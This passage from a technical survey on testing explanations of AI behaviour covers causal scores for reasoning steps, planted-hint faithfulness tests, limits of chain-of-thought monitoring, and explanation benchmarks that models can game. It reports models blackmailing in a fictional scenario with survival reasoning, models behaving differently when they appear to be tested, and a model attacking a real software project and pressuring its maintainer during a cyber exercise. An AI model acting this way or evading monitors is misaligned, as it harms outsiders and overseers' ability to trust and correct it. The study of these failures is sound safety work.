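Here the model answered correctly using S. We keep the steps before sₜ, replace sₜ with a flawed version s̄ₜ, and let the model write new steps s′ from there. PN is the probability that the answer would then have been wrong. If S′ is the altered chain, the probability that the step is both necessary and sufficient is

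PNS(S, s̄ₜ, q) = P(A_S = y, A_S′ ≠ y)

If the original chain always gives the correct answer, this simplifies to 1 − P(A = y | do(S′)), which researchers can estimate by generating continuations.

For the code reviewer, y is approval. Suppose the reviewer always approves after writing its sentence about the tests, but approves in only 30 of 100 continuations when we replace that sentence. The PNS is then about 0.7. If a hidden route would produce approval without the sentence, the reviewer approves in all 100 continuations and the PNS is about 0. The PNS is a graded version of the but-for test, so it also misses overdetermined causes.

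Yu and colleagues used the score to shorten written reasoning. Their algorithm first checks that the whole chain leads to the correct answer, and if so sets PS to 1. It then replaces each step in turn, generates several continuations, and drops the step if its estimated PNS is below a threshold. These are results for Qwen-2.5-72B, a model from Alibaba:

| Questions | Steps before and after | Accuracy before and after |
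|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM-8k) | 8.1 and 2.0 | 90.0% and 97.0% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 3.7 and 3.0 | 69.7% and 74.5% |
| Harder maths (MATH-500) | 9.2 and 5.1 | 82.6% and 87.4% |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 12.5 and 12.3 | 16.7% and 23.3% |

Reasoning on hard problems, like reasoning on easy ones, can include text that doesn't contribute to the answer. When DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, wrote the chains for the competition problems, the method cut them from 157.8 steps to 68.3, and accuracy rose from 79.2% to 92.6%.

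These scores show which steps help to reach a correct answer, not whether the model's stated reasons are its real ones, so an overseer can't use them to measure honesty. The model that judges the continuations also checks whether they are coherent and logical, so a step can score well because the argument would be incomplete without it, even if the answer would be the same.

Yu and colleagues also assume that each step depends only on the question and the steps before it. This is reasonable for a standard language model on one fixed prompt, because the model calculates its activations from exactly those inputs. But because the test never changes the prompt, it can't reveal whether some feature of the prompt, such as a sign that the user wants a yes, shapes both the text and the answer.

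### Why sampling has to replace proof

An abductive explanation of the approval in terms of the text would have to guarantee that, given a particular sentence, the reviewer approves whatever else it writes. This would be hard to verify, because a 100-word text from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible versions, and verifiers already struggle with small image networks. The guarantee would also almost always be false, because the rest of the text could reverse the decision, for example by ending with "On reflection, I'll reject it."

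A more sensible domain is the set of texts the model might plausibly write. Some texts are more likely than others, but no sharp boundary separates the plausible ones from the rest. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call a full description of this set intractable. They instead sample from it by keeping the text up to some point and repeatedly letting the model write the rest.

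The result is an estimate for one prompt. If the reviewer approves in all 100 continuations sampled after its sentence, we can be 95% confident that it would reject in fewer than about 3% of all such continuations. That is good evidence that the sentence is nearly sufficient for approval on that prompt, but it doesn't rule out one rejection in every thousand runs.

The source of the replacement text also matters. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns into the reasoning of models that were about to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. Sentences written by hand or taken from other texts changed the blackmail rate very little. When the researchers resampled until the model produced a sentence with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and for some targets the blackmail stopped. Handwritten sentences left the surrounding reasoning unchanged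 in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for resampled ones. An edit that changes nothing may therefore show only that the model ignored an odd sentence.

### Which sentences make a difference

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure the effect of a sentence Sᵢ by generating 100 continuations that include it and 100 that start just before it. From the second group, they keep only those whose replacement sentence Tᵢ means something different. The importance of the sentence is

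importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A)]

where A and A′ are the answers with and without the sentence, ≉ means "differs in meaning from", and D_KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is 0 if they are identical.

The researchers applied this to 20 solutions of hard maths problems, which averaged 144 sentences each. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work mattered most. Calculations mattered most under a different test, in which the researchers interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately. The results probably differ because an earlier plan often makes a calculation almost inevitable, so if we remove the calculation and let the model continue, it does the calculation anyway.

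The same problem arises when a model restates a deleted idea later in the text, which is preemption with the later sentence as the backup. Macar and colleagues count how many times they have to resample before an idea stays out, then measure its importance using only continuations that never contain it. This resembles Halpern's method of holding a backup off, but it isn't quite the same, because continuations without the idea may differ in other ways too.

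The blackmail scenario was studied in four models, using 20 reasoning texts from each that led to blackmail. Some of these texts contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sentences stopped reappearing after one to four resamplings, and removing them barely changed how often the model chose blackmail (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had more effect.

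Macar and colleagues suggest that the survival sentences were mostly rationalisations. The experiment shows that writing them contributed little to the plan, but it can't rule out that a concern for survival, represented in the activations, led to both the sentences and the plan.

### Planted hints

To check whether a stated reason is the real one, researchers need a factor whose influence they can establish without relying on the model's written reasoning. They usually add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", ask the question with and without it, and keep the cases where the hint changes the model's answer to B. In those cases the hint is a but-for cause of the answer, apart from random variation. The researchers then check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

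Researchers at Anthropic ran the best-known version in 2025. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints in as few as 25% of such cases. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives the study's range as 1% to 20%. The figures probably differ because the kinds of hint differ.

Newer results vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports that Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, which depended more on training method than on model size. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) reports 89.4% for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

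Hint tests are designed to count only cases where the answer changes, so they miss overdetermined influences. In the first row of the code reviewer's table, the user's wishes are part of a joint cause, but a hint test on those wishes would discard that row.

Jia and colleagues tried to replace hints with measurements that work on any task. With P for the prompt, C for the written reasoning and A for the answer, they require three properties:

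- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, so little uncertainty about the answer remains for someone who has read the text.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, so the prompt gives almost no further information about the answer once we know the text.
- Necessity: changing the text changes the answer.

None of these properties implies the others. For example, a text can contain everything needed to predict the answer even when the model answers directly from the prompt. Completeness is close to an exclusion claim, because it requires that the prompt affected the answer only through the text.

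These properties proved difficult to measure. One measure of necessity compared the model's answers with and without access to its own text, but it ranked the two models in the wrong order. Jia and colleagues had better results with a measure of how sensitive the answer was to small changes in each word's representation. However, they checked these rankings only against how often each model acknowledged hints.

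Even a complete text can leave a reason unstated. Macar and colleagues took 40 questions on which a hint made a wrong answer more common. For each, they chose a text that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. Models also wrote "Wait", which often signals second thoughts, 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

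The text was therefore a cause of the answer, and the hint influenced the answer through many slightly biased choices in that text. A monitor could read every sentence that affected the answer and still not detect the hint.

Ordinary details can have a similar effect. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) gave seven reasoning models everyday choices, such as which flight to book, and added a passing remark against the option each model had preferred. When a model switched, a monitor that knew which remark to look for found the remark's influence in the written reasoning only 16% of the time. Telling the models to focus on practical factors such as price and convenience cut this to 5%, although the remarks still changed their choices. A developer who adds such an instruction to reduce bias may mainly make the bias harder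 to detect.

### Whether hard tasks force reasoning onto the page

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue that a model's written reasoning is more trustworthy when the task is hard. In a transformer, results pass only from earlier layers to later ones, so a late result can reach the early layers again only if the model writes a word, which becomes part of the input for the next step. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, which acts as the model's working memory. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the most severe risks, such as sabotage that avoids detection, would require reasoning of this kind.

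They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee monitorability. Some of the reasoning has to appear, but the text might contain only the innocent part.

Duzan and Stickland tested the idea by splitting each remark into a chain of facts. For instance, the model had to work out that an airline belonged to one company, which used a second company, which had been fined over wages, instead of reading directly that the airline's parent company had underpaid its staff. The real chains were longer, and their facts were scattered through the prompt. The researchers confirmed that the models could follow these chains only by reasoning in text. The monitor's detection rate rose from 12% to 51%. Korbak and colleagues' argument predicts this improvement, but the monitor still missed about half of the cases.

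Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, separate two things that a model might need text for: reaching the answer, and taking a particular factor into account. They asked models to diagnose thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient, and removed one fact at a time. If p₁₁ is the probability of a correct diagnosis with the fact present and p₀₁ the probability without it, both with written reasoning, they calculate

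R = max(0, p₁₁ − p₀₁) / p₁₁

If a model is right 50% of the time when the prompt includes the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't, R is 0.2, so the patient's sex must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. R is also a lower bound on a probability of necessity, but for a fact in the prompt rather than a step in the written reasoning.

They then kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without written reasoning, so the text couldn't be justifying an answer the model already had. In Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers in these cases, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model almost never wrote that either had influenced its answer.

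Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model wrote out the rest of the diagnosis and then added the influence of sex at the end without writing it down. They took texts written without the fact, cut them off where the model had settled on an answer, and inserted the fact into the prompt while keeping the text and its activations unchanged. This produced only about 7% of the fact's total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field, so most of the influence had passed through the written reasoning, much as the influence of the hints did in Macar and colleagues' experiment.

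Bürger and colleagues expect text to become reliable when a model has to spend many consecutive steps on the factor itself. Their evidence comes from harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters, and it depends on their assumption that a trustworthy text should mention any fact with a sizeable, systematic effect.

The most capable models now need written reasoning for fewer tasks. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what the leading developers had disclosed by October 2026. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than its earlier models and could do far more tasks without written reasoning. Press reports attributed this to a "looped" design that lets the model do more reasoning between words, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed that design. If the reports are right, Korbak and colleagues'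 argument still applies, but only to longer chains of reasoning than before.

The other developers' reports are mixed. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though the model's reasoning was still legible and informative. Anthropic's audits kept finding unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. Each company uses its own tests, so nobody can directly compare these results with each other or with the 25% from 2025.

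Davies and Bearman recommend a set of tests because written reasoning can mislead in different ways. Planted hints can expose a justification written after the fact. Editing or deleting steps can show whether the model needs the text to be there but does not use what it says. Rewording the text while keeping its meaning can reveal information hidden in the exact wording. OpenAI has seen no evidence of such hidden information in Astra. A model that passes one of these tests can still fail another, and Davies and Bearman found no leading developer that reports results for all three.

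## Which notions hold when the model adapts to the test

A test of explanations can work well on today's models and fail on later ones, because developers keep the models that pass. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A score may track explanation quality in current systems but may stop tracking it if developers build new systems mainly to raise the score.

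We can describe the problem as a game. The overseer moves first and chooses a notion of explanation and a test for it. A supplier, which may be a developer or just a training process, then chooses a model f and an explanation e. The test withstands the game if

for every f and e that the supplier could choose: e passes the test on f → e is true of f

Researchers usually check only the weaker claim that explanations that pass the test are mostly true for the models they have studied. A supplier can select a model to pass the test without intending to deceive anyone, for example by releasing whichever of its models scores best.

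Models and explanations can adapt in three ways. A model can behave differently when someone tests it, training can optimise the model for an explanation score, and an explainer can pick the most convenient of several true explanations.

### Different behaviour under test

Two common scores for explanations measure how a model reacts when words go missing. Suppose a classifier gives a text x the label y with confidence f(y | x), and an explanation highlights some of the words, e. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, define the scores as

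sufficiency = f(y | e alone) − f(y | x)

comprehensiveness = f(y | x) − f(y | x without e)

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores both depend on how the model treats incomplete texts, which it rarely receives in ordinary use. People read a high sufficiency score as evidence that the highlighted words were enough for the prediction, and a high comprehensiveness score as evidence that the model needed them. Hsia and colleagues altered a film-review classifier so that only its responses to incomplete texts changed. For one highlighting method, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and highlighted words for complete reviews stayed the same. For words highlighted at random, it rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that the best real method had scored on the original classifier.

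The scores describe the altered classifier correctly, since its confidence does drop without the highlighted words. But they don't justify a conclusion about how it processes complete reviews.

The code reviewer similarly follows the tests (T) in apparent evaluations (E) and the user's wishes (S) in real work. An overseer could run a million apparent evaluations and never see the user's wishes change a decision. This is plausible because some current models write that they suspect they are being tested.

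### Training on an explanation score

Some scores reward explanations that contain no information about what influenced the model's answer. In the counterfactual test, researchers insert a word into a question and, if the model's answer changes, check whether its explanation mentions the word. The score is the share of influential words that the explanations mention, so a model can get full marks by repeating the whole question every time.

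Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) formally define this weakness in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations*. A score is α-gameable if some model can reach α even though its mentions of a word are statistically independent of whether the word mattered. They prove that the counterfactual test is 1-gameable, the worst possible result, while the correlation between mention and influence is at most 0-gameable. The two scores also rank real models differently. Across 75 models and a range of prompts, the counterfactual test accounted for only 9% of the variance in a correlation score.

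However, the definition is easy to satisfy. A model could reliably mention nine harmless influences, never mention a tenth, and still have a high correlation, even if the tenth is the one the overseer cares about.

A score can also reward false statements. A natural-language autoencoder has a verbalizer, which describes a network's activation in words, and a reconstructor, which tries to recover the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate recovery, and users often take accurate recovery as a sign that the description is true. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed specific claims one at a time in descriptions of activations from the language model Qwen-2.5-7B. Recovery depended measurably on only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. The test isn't very sensitive, so the real share may be higher, but the score seems to reflect the gist of a description much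 more than its details.

In small artificial settings where Dingeto knew every fact, all five standard training runs produced private codes, which are false statements that the reconstructor had learned to rely on, so that correcting them would have lowered the score. A separately trained reconstructor revealed the codes because it relied on only 8% to 23% of the coded statements, while the original relied on 53% to 89%. True statements remained useful to both.

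Dingeto's remedy is to train the model under study so that a simple probe can read certain facts from its activations. Dingeto tested this on Pythia-160M, a small language model, against an adversary that edited descriptions to score well while stating falsehoods. A newly trained probe still distinguished true claims from false ones with a score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Without the extra training, the probe scored 0.51. The training protects only facts chosen in advance, so the probe can't check claims about whether an input looks like an evaluation unless someone thought to include that fact.

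### Choosing among true explanations

When T, S and E are all true, the code reviewer's approval has two abductive explanations, {T, E} and {T, S}. A developer who wants to avoid discussing evaluations can report {T, S} and supply a valid proof. A test for truth can't detect the omission of E, because the report is true. *Fair and Adequate Explanations* makes a similar point about counterfactual explanations, which can hide biases because each is partial.

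Asking for all the explanations is often impractical, since a single decision can have exponentially many, as *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) notes. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, combine them into one formula, the complete reason, by joining them with "or". For this approval it is

T ∧ (E ∨ S)

Every decision has exactly one complete reason, up to rewording, so the supplier has nothing to choose between. Darwiche and Hirth can compute it in time proportional to the size of the classifier, once someone has converted the classifier into a suitable logical circuit. Researchers have converted some types of neural network into such circuits, but a large language model is far beyond these methods. Darwiche and Hirth also warn that some algorithms list only enough sufficient conditions to cover every approval, and so may skip "T and S". Their example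 is a function with the same form as the code reviewer's rule.

### What each test quantifies over

A proof over the whole domain holds no matter how the supplier chose the model, because a sound verifier never certifies a claim that has an exception. The supplier can still influence what gets proved by narrowing the domain to cases that look like evaluations or by leaving E off the list of variables. The overseer therefore has to fix the domain and the variables before the supplier chooses the model.

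A sampled test constrains the model's behavior only on the inputs sampled. A random sample with no failures limits how high the failure rate is likely to be, but only for inputs drawn the same way. Even when the model had not adapted to the test, most of the sampled circuits that Hadad and colleagues checked failed on nearly identical images.

Outside auditors have a harder task. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider auditors who see only a company's decisions and explanations for randomly drawn cases. Each explanation comes with a region around the case and a simple rule that should match the model throughout that region. Abductive explanations have this form, where the region contains every input that shares the chosen features and the rule is "same output". Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that auditors need roughly 1/λ cases to estimate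 how often the explanations are inaccurate, where λ is the smallest probability that a random case falls inside an explanation's region. With substantially fewer cases, any auditing procedure will be wrong at least a third of the time for some model and explainer.

In practice, 1/λ can be very large. If an explanation fixes 20 independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be true or false, 1/λ is about a million. In an artificial dataset of nested spheres in d dimensions, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show that a locally linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere either fails on at least a sixth of its region or has a region with probability at most 3^(1−d), which is less than 10⁻⁴⁷ when d = 100. They conclude that auditors need more access to the model. If auditors could run it on inputs they chose, they could sample inside a region directly, but they would still check only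 some of the region's inputs.

Regularities guarantee even less, because they describe only observed cases. An overseer who has seen only the four rows of the code reviewer's table that look like evaluations knows nothing about the other four. Sixteen rules fit the four observed rows, including "approve when the tests pass" and the true rule. Whether a factor is an INUS condition, or a cause under the NESS test, depends on which of the sixteen is true.

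A claim that something was an actual cause is different because it comes with a witness, meaning a changed value for the cause and a list of facts to hold fixed. The overseer can rerun the model with those settings and see whether the output changes. This test still works if the model reacts unusually to interventions, because the claim is about how the model reacts to that intervention. But the rerun can't show that the activations called "looks like an evaluation" are correctly labeled.

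Under the 2015 version of the definition, a supplied witness for AC2 is easy to check, but Halpern shows that confirming AC3, the minimality clause, requires a search. Under the 2005 version, even checking a supplied witness for AC2 can require a search, because the outcome must survive many combinations of other changes. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, place the 2005 version in a harder class of problems. This is a practical reason for an overseer who doesn't trust the supplier to prefer the 2015 version.

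### Why false exclusion claims are the main risk

A supplier usually gains more from denying that a factor mattered than from inventing one that did. Overseers worry about improper influences, such as the user's wishes, and a convincing denial helps to get a model approved. If false, even an explanation such as "It approved the change because the tests passed" does most of its harm by implying that nothing improper was involved. A false claim of influence can also be useful, for example if a developer wants credit for a safety rule that had no effect, but the overseer can then ask for a witness, a run that shows the influence. No single run can prove an exclusion claim, and a supplier can easily produce thousands of runs in which the factor made no difference.

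In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) argue that a company explaining its decisions can act like a bouncer who invents an acceptable reason for turning someone away. They prove that a single explanation can never show that a factor went unused. For any one decision, exactly half of all the yes-or-no rules that ignore the factor give the same answer, so the company can always cite one of them. Users can catch a company that falsely denies using the factor by finding two inputs that differ only in that factor but receive different decisions.

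Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small networks on German credit data and replaced applicants' sensitive features with those of other applicants. Changing sex and personal status altered 0.27% of decisions, and changing four sensitive features together altered 4.25%. At those rates, a user would need about 1,700 pairs of original and altered profiles for a 99% chance of detecting the influence of sex and personal status, and about 106 pairs for all four features. (The paper gives 2,555 and 160, but at its reported rates those figures correspond to a 99.9% chance.) Nobody had selected these networks to pass a test. If a factor changes the decision in a fraction p of pairs, a 99% chance of detection takes about 4.6/p pairs, so selecting models for a small p greatly increases the number of pairs needed.

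Logic can tell us exactly where an exclusion claim fails. *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (2021) gives a formula for the approvals that depend on a protected factor, one that should not affect decisions. With S as the protected factor, it is

Approve ∧ ¬(∀S · Approve)

The part in brackets means "approve regardless of what the user wants", which for the code reviewer is "E and T". The remaining approvals are those with "not-E and S", and the matching formula for rejections gives "not-E and not-S". The claim "the user's wishes play no part" is therefore true for every input that looks like an evaluation and false for every other input.

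Darwiche and Hirth prove that changing only protected features can reverse a decision exactly when every abductive explanation of it contains a protected feature, so one proved explanation without S is enough to show that changing the user's wishes alone could not have reversed the decision. They also prove that a model's decisions depend on a protected feature on some input exactly when that feature appears in an explanation of at least one decision. The explanation {T, S} therefore shows that the user's wishes matter on some input, even though changing S alone has no effect on the approval that {T, S} explains.

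| Exclusion claim about S | What would prove it | Verdict for the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Changing only S would not have reversed this decision | one proved explanation without S | true, by {T, E} |
| S is irrelevant to this decision | proof that no explanation of it contains S | false, by {T, S} |
| S was not part of an actual cause | a search through every set of changes and held facts | depends on the network's internal routes |
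| S never affects any decision | proof that no explanation of any decision contains S | false |

A supplier can prove the claim in the top row and let readers mistake it for one of the other claims. If S and E are both protected, even the claim in the top row fails, because every explanation contains S or E.

When components are redundant, removing just one may not change the model's output, so an overseer has to remove them in groups. Testing every group of up to three components among 100 takes 166,750 tests, and more if the overseer also varies which other facts are held fixed. Training a model to pass single-component tests could favour redundancy, because redundant models pass them. A negative result would then be weak evidence that the component played no part.

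### Selections that leak the answer

An explanation can seem to predict a model's output well because of which features it shows, whatever their values. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives the example of an explainer that shows a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it isn't. The patient's actual height or hair colour is no evidence of pneumonia, but anyone who learns the pattern can infer the diagnosis from which feature is shown.

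Let v be a set of features, xᵥ = a their values, and Eᵥ a variable that is 1 if the explainer chose to show v. The explanation is encoding, which means that its selection leaks the answer y, if

y depends on Eᵥ even when we know that xᵥ = a

for some set of explanations that occurs with positive probability. Without a leak, a reader learns as much from the values as from the whole explanation.

In one type of leak, the explanations hide a factor that determines which other factors matter, as E does in the code reviewer. Suppose an explainer shows only T when the input looks like an evaluation and only S otherwise. If all eight rows are equally likely, a reader who knows only that the tests passed should expect approval 75% of the time. But a reader who also knows that the explainer chose to show T can infer that the input looked like an evaluation, and so can be certain of approval. The explanations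 therefore predict every decision without mentioning E.

Several established scores fail to penalise this leak. ROAR and FRESH remove the chosen features, check how well the rest predict the answer, and score the explanation higher when they predict worse. In the code reviewer, the remaining features predict no better than a coin toss, so the leaking explainer gets the best possible score. Puli and colleagues prove the same for a noisy version of this rule.

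Another score, EVAL-X, asks how well the values predict the answer without the information in the selection. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never leaks, which they call weak detection. Strong detection would require every explanation without a leak to beat every explanation with one. EVAL-X doesn't achieve this, particularly when explanations have to be short. Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for leaking:

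STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · (average information that Eᵥ gives about y once xᵥ is known)

They prove that a large enough α gives strong detection. With α = 20, the value they use, we can calculate the scores for the code reviewer:

| Explainer | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|
| Shows E and whichever of T and S decides | 0 | 0 |
| Shows only whichever of T and S decides | −0.29 | −4.60 |
| Always shows T | −0.56 | −0.56 |

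Under EVAL-X, an overseer who allows only one feature per explanation would choose the explainer that leaks, but STRIPE-X reverses the order. In this example, every explanation without a leak scores at least −0.69, the score for guessing between two equally common answers, so any lower score means the explanation leaks. Outside a toy example, someone has to estimate the probabilities with trained models, and Puli and colleagues acknowledge that poor estimates can make the score misleading.

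Leaks also occur without training on a score. Puli and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 to judge reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed either by "That is it" or by an instruction to swap the two adjectives. They told it to list every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that described the film but omitted the sentence that determined which adjective applied to it. Its explanations had a STRIPE-X score of −2.78.

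An exact abductive explanation can't leak in this sense because its values already guarantee the output, so the selection of those values can't add anything about the answer. Showing T alone would also fail the verifier's test. Leaks are a danger when explanations are scored on prediction instead of proved.

### A guarantee from a hostile selector

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, obtain a guarantee by adding an opponent. Arthur is a classifier that sees only a selected feature of each input. Merlin selects features that help Arthur find the right class, and the opponent, Morgana, selects features that lead Arthur to the wrong one. Arthur isn't told which of them chose the feature and may answer "Don't know".

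If Merlin and Arthur agree on a code for signalling the decision, Morgana can use it too. In the code reviewer, suppose Merlin shows T in apparent evaluations and S otherwise, and Arthur reads a true value as approval and a false one as rejection. When the tests pass but the user doesn't want a yes and the input looks like real work, the reviewer rejects the change. Morgana shows that the tests passed, and Arthur wrongly answers "approve". Morgana can mislead Arthur like this in four of the eight rows. If explanations may contain two facts, Merlin can show E as well, and Morgana has no combination that misleads Arthur.

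The guarantee concerns precision, the average probability that another input with the selected feature belongs to the same class. Let ε_c be the share of inputs that Arthur fails to classify correctly with Merlin's features, and ε_s the share on which Morgana produces a wrong class, each measured in the class where it is larger. Then

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller one, α is Morgana's success rate relative to Merlin's on inputs where Merlin's features are available, and κ measures how unevenly features cluster in the two classes. If both error rates are 5% and B, α and κ are all 1, precision is at least 90%. If κ is 6 instead, the guarantee falls to 71%.

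Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate κ with a dataset in which one class contains six pictures of a single fish and one picture of six fruits, and the other contains six pictures of a single fruit and one of six fish. Merlin can show a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and this strategy fails on only two of the fourteen pictures. But each individual fish appears once in each class, so the precision of each fish as a feature is only 50%. Nobody can yet calculate κ for realistic data, so they have to assume that it is small.

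They also tested whether the system could conceal discrimination. They trained it on census data to accept only men, let Merlin show one feature per person, and penalised Merlin for showing sex. When Morgana was left out of training, Merlin signalled sex by showing education for men and working hours for women. When Arthur also had to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin went back to showing sex. A larger penalty stopped this, but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance, so the system no longer discriminated.

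The guarantee is about information rather than causation. Wäldchen and colleagues removed marital status and relationship from the data because they correlate strongly with sex, and with those features included, Merlin could use them instead. The method also applies only to classifiers that decide from the selected features, so it doesn't explain an existing language model. An auditor's Morgana must also be about as capable as the supplier's Merlin, which may be difficult when the supplier has the strongest models.

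### Failures, repairs and costs

| Notion and test | False claim that can pass | Repair | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive explanation, with a proof | "Passing tests guarantee approval", proved only for apparent evaluations; "E is irrelevant", inferred from {T, S} alone | The overseer fixes the domain and variables first and asks for the complete reason | Proofs are feasible only for small networks |
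| Minimal sufficient condition, tested on samples | "Passing tests guarantee approval", when every sample looks like an evaluation | Sample from real use, and search for counterexamples inside the region | About 1/λ cases without control over the inputs; rare exceptions can remain |
| INUS condition or NESS test, from observed regularities | "The user's wishes are never part of what guarantees approval" | Observe cases that separate the factors, and intervene | Access to the model; unobserved cases remain open |
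| Actual cause, claimed | "The look of an evaluation caused this", when the activations represent something else | Rerun the witness and test the variable separately | Few runs for the witness, many more for the variable |
| Actual cause, denied | "The user's wishes played no part", after changing S alone | Test groups of factors under every choice of held facts | Grows exponentially with the number of variables |
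| Selected features, scored by prediction | "Only the test results mattered", when the selection reveals E | Penalise leaks or add a hostile selector | Reliable probability estimates, or an opponent as capable as the explainer |

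## Explaining one incident: cause, motive and repair

After a model does something harmful, investigators usually want to know what caused the action, what the model was after, and what change would prevent a repeat. These questions call for different notions of explanation:

| Question | Notion | How to test an answer |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the action? | actual cause | Change a fact about the run, hold others fixed where necessary, and see whether the action still occurs |
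| What was the model after? | causes separated by contrast | Set up a case in which two possible motives call for different actions |
| What would prevent a repeat? | contrastive explanation | Find a smallest change that stops the action, then check that it works in other cases |

A motive here is something that the model's choices depend on. Saying that a model sought approval means that it would have acted differently if a different action had earned approval. This definition makes claims about motive testable without assuming anything about feelings.

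### An attack during a test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

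UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

During the attack the model called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. That suggests the simple explanation that it attacked because it believed they were simulated. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute's researchers were not yet sure how far the model had believed this.

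### Replays as but-for tests

The institute's researchers (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*) tested the explanation by replaying the incident with different information. On long tasks, a model's earlier work no longer fits in its input, so a summary replaces it. The researchers edited the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, then let the model continue. A simulator with no internet access supplied the results of the model's actions.

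The researchers wrote 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no edits to all 16. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays that included every edit. If each of these replays had the same chance of an attack, we can be 95% confident that the chance was above 88%.

The lack of information that the target was real therefore fails the but-for test, because supplying it didn't stop the attack. The model's own misleading words, such as "personas", also fail the test, because Järviniemi and colleagues had replaced them with neutral ones before any of the replays and the model still attacked.

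This doesn't show that the model's view of its target played no part, because the attack may have been overdetermined. Taking the target to be simulated and being determined to finish the exercise might each have been enough. The replays would look the same if only the determination mattered. To distinguish these two possibilities, investigators would also have to weaken the determination, perhaps by giving the model an easy legitimate route to the data, and then see whether information about the target made a difference.

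The replays with all 16 edits do remove several possible reasons at once. According to the edited summary, the maintainer was real and not an authorised target, and an attack would have real consequences and wouldn't help complete the exercise. But the summary still listed the attack among the next steps, and the original instructions told the model not to give up if its first approach failed. Either could have been enough to keep the model going.

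Adding a direct prohibition did make a large difference. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays. They tested the prohibition only in combination with the 16 edits, so the result doesn't show whether it would have worked alone. With the edits in place, though, the lack of a direct prohibition was a but-for cause of most of the attacks.

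The replays also don't explain why the model started the attack. They begin when it is already committed, so they test only why it continued. Nine of the original 43 runs involved unsanctioned action, and something must account for the difference between those runs and the rest, even if it was only chance in the model's choice of words.

### What the model said about its target

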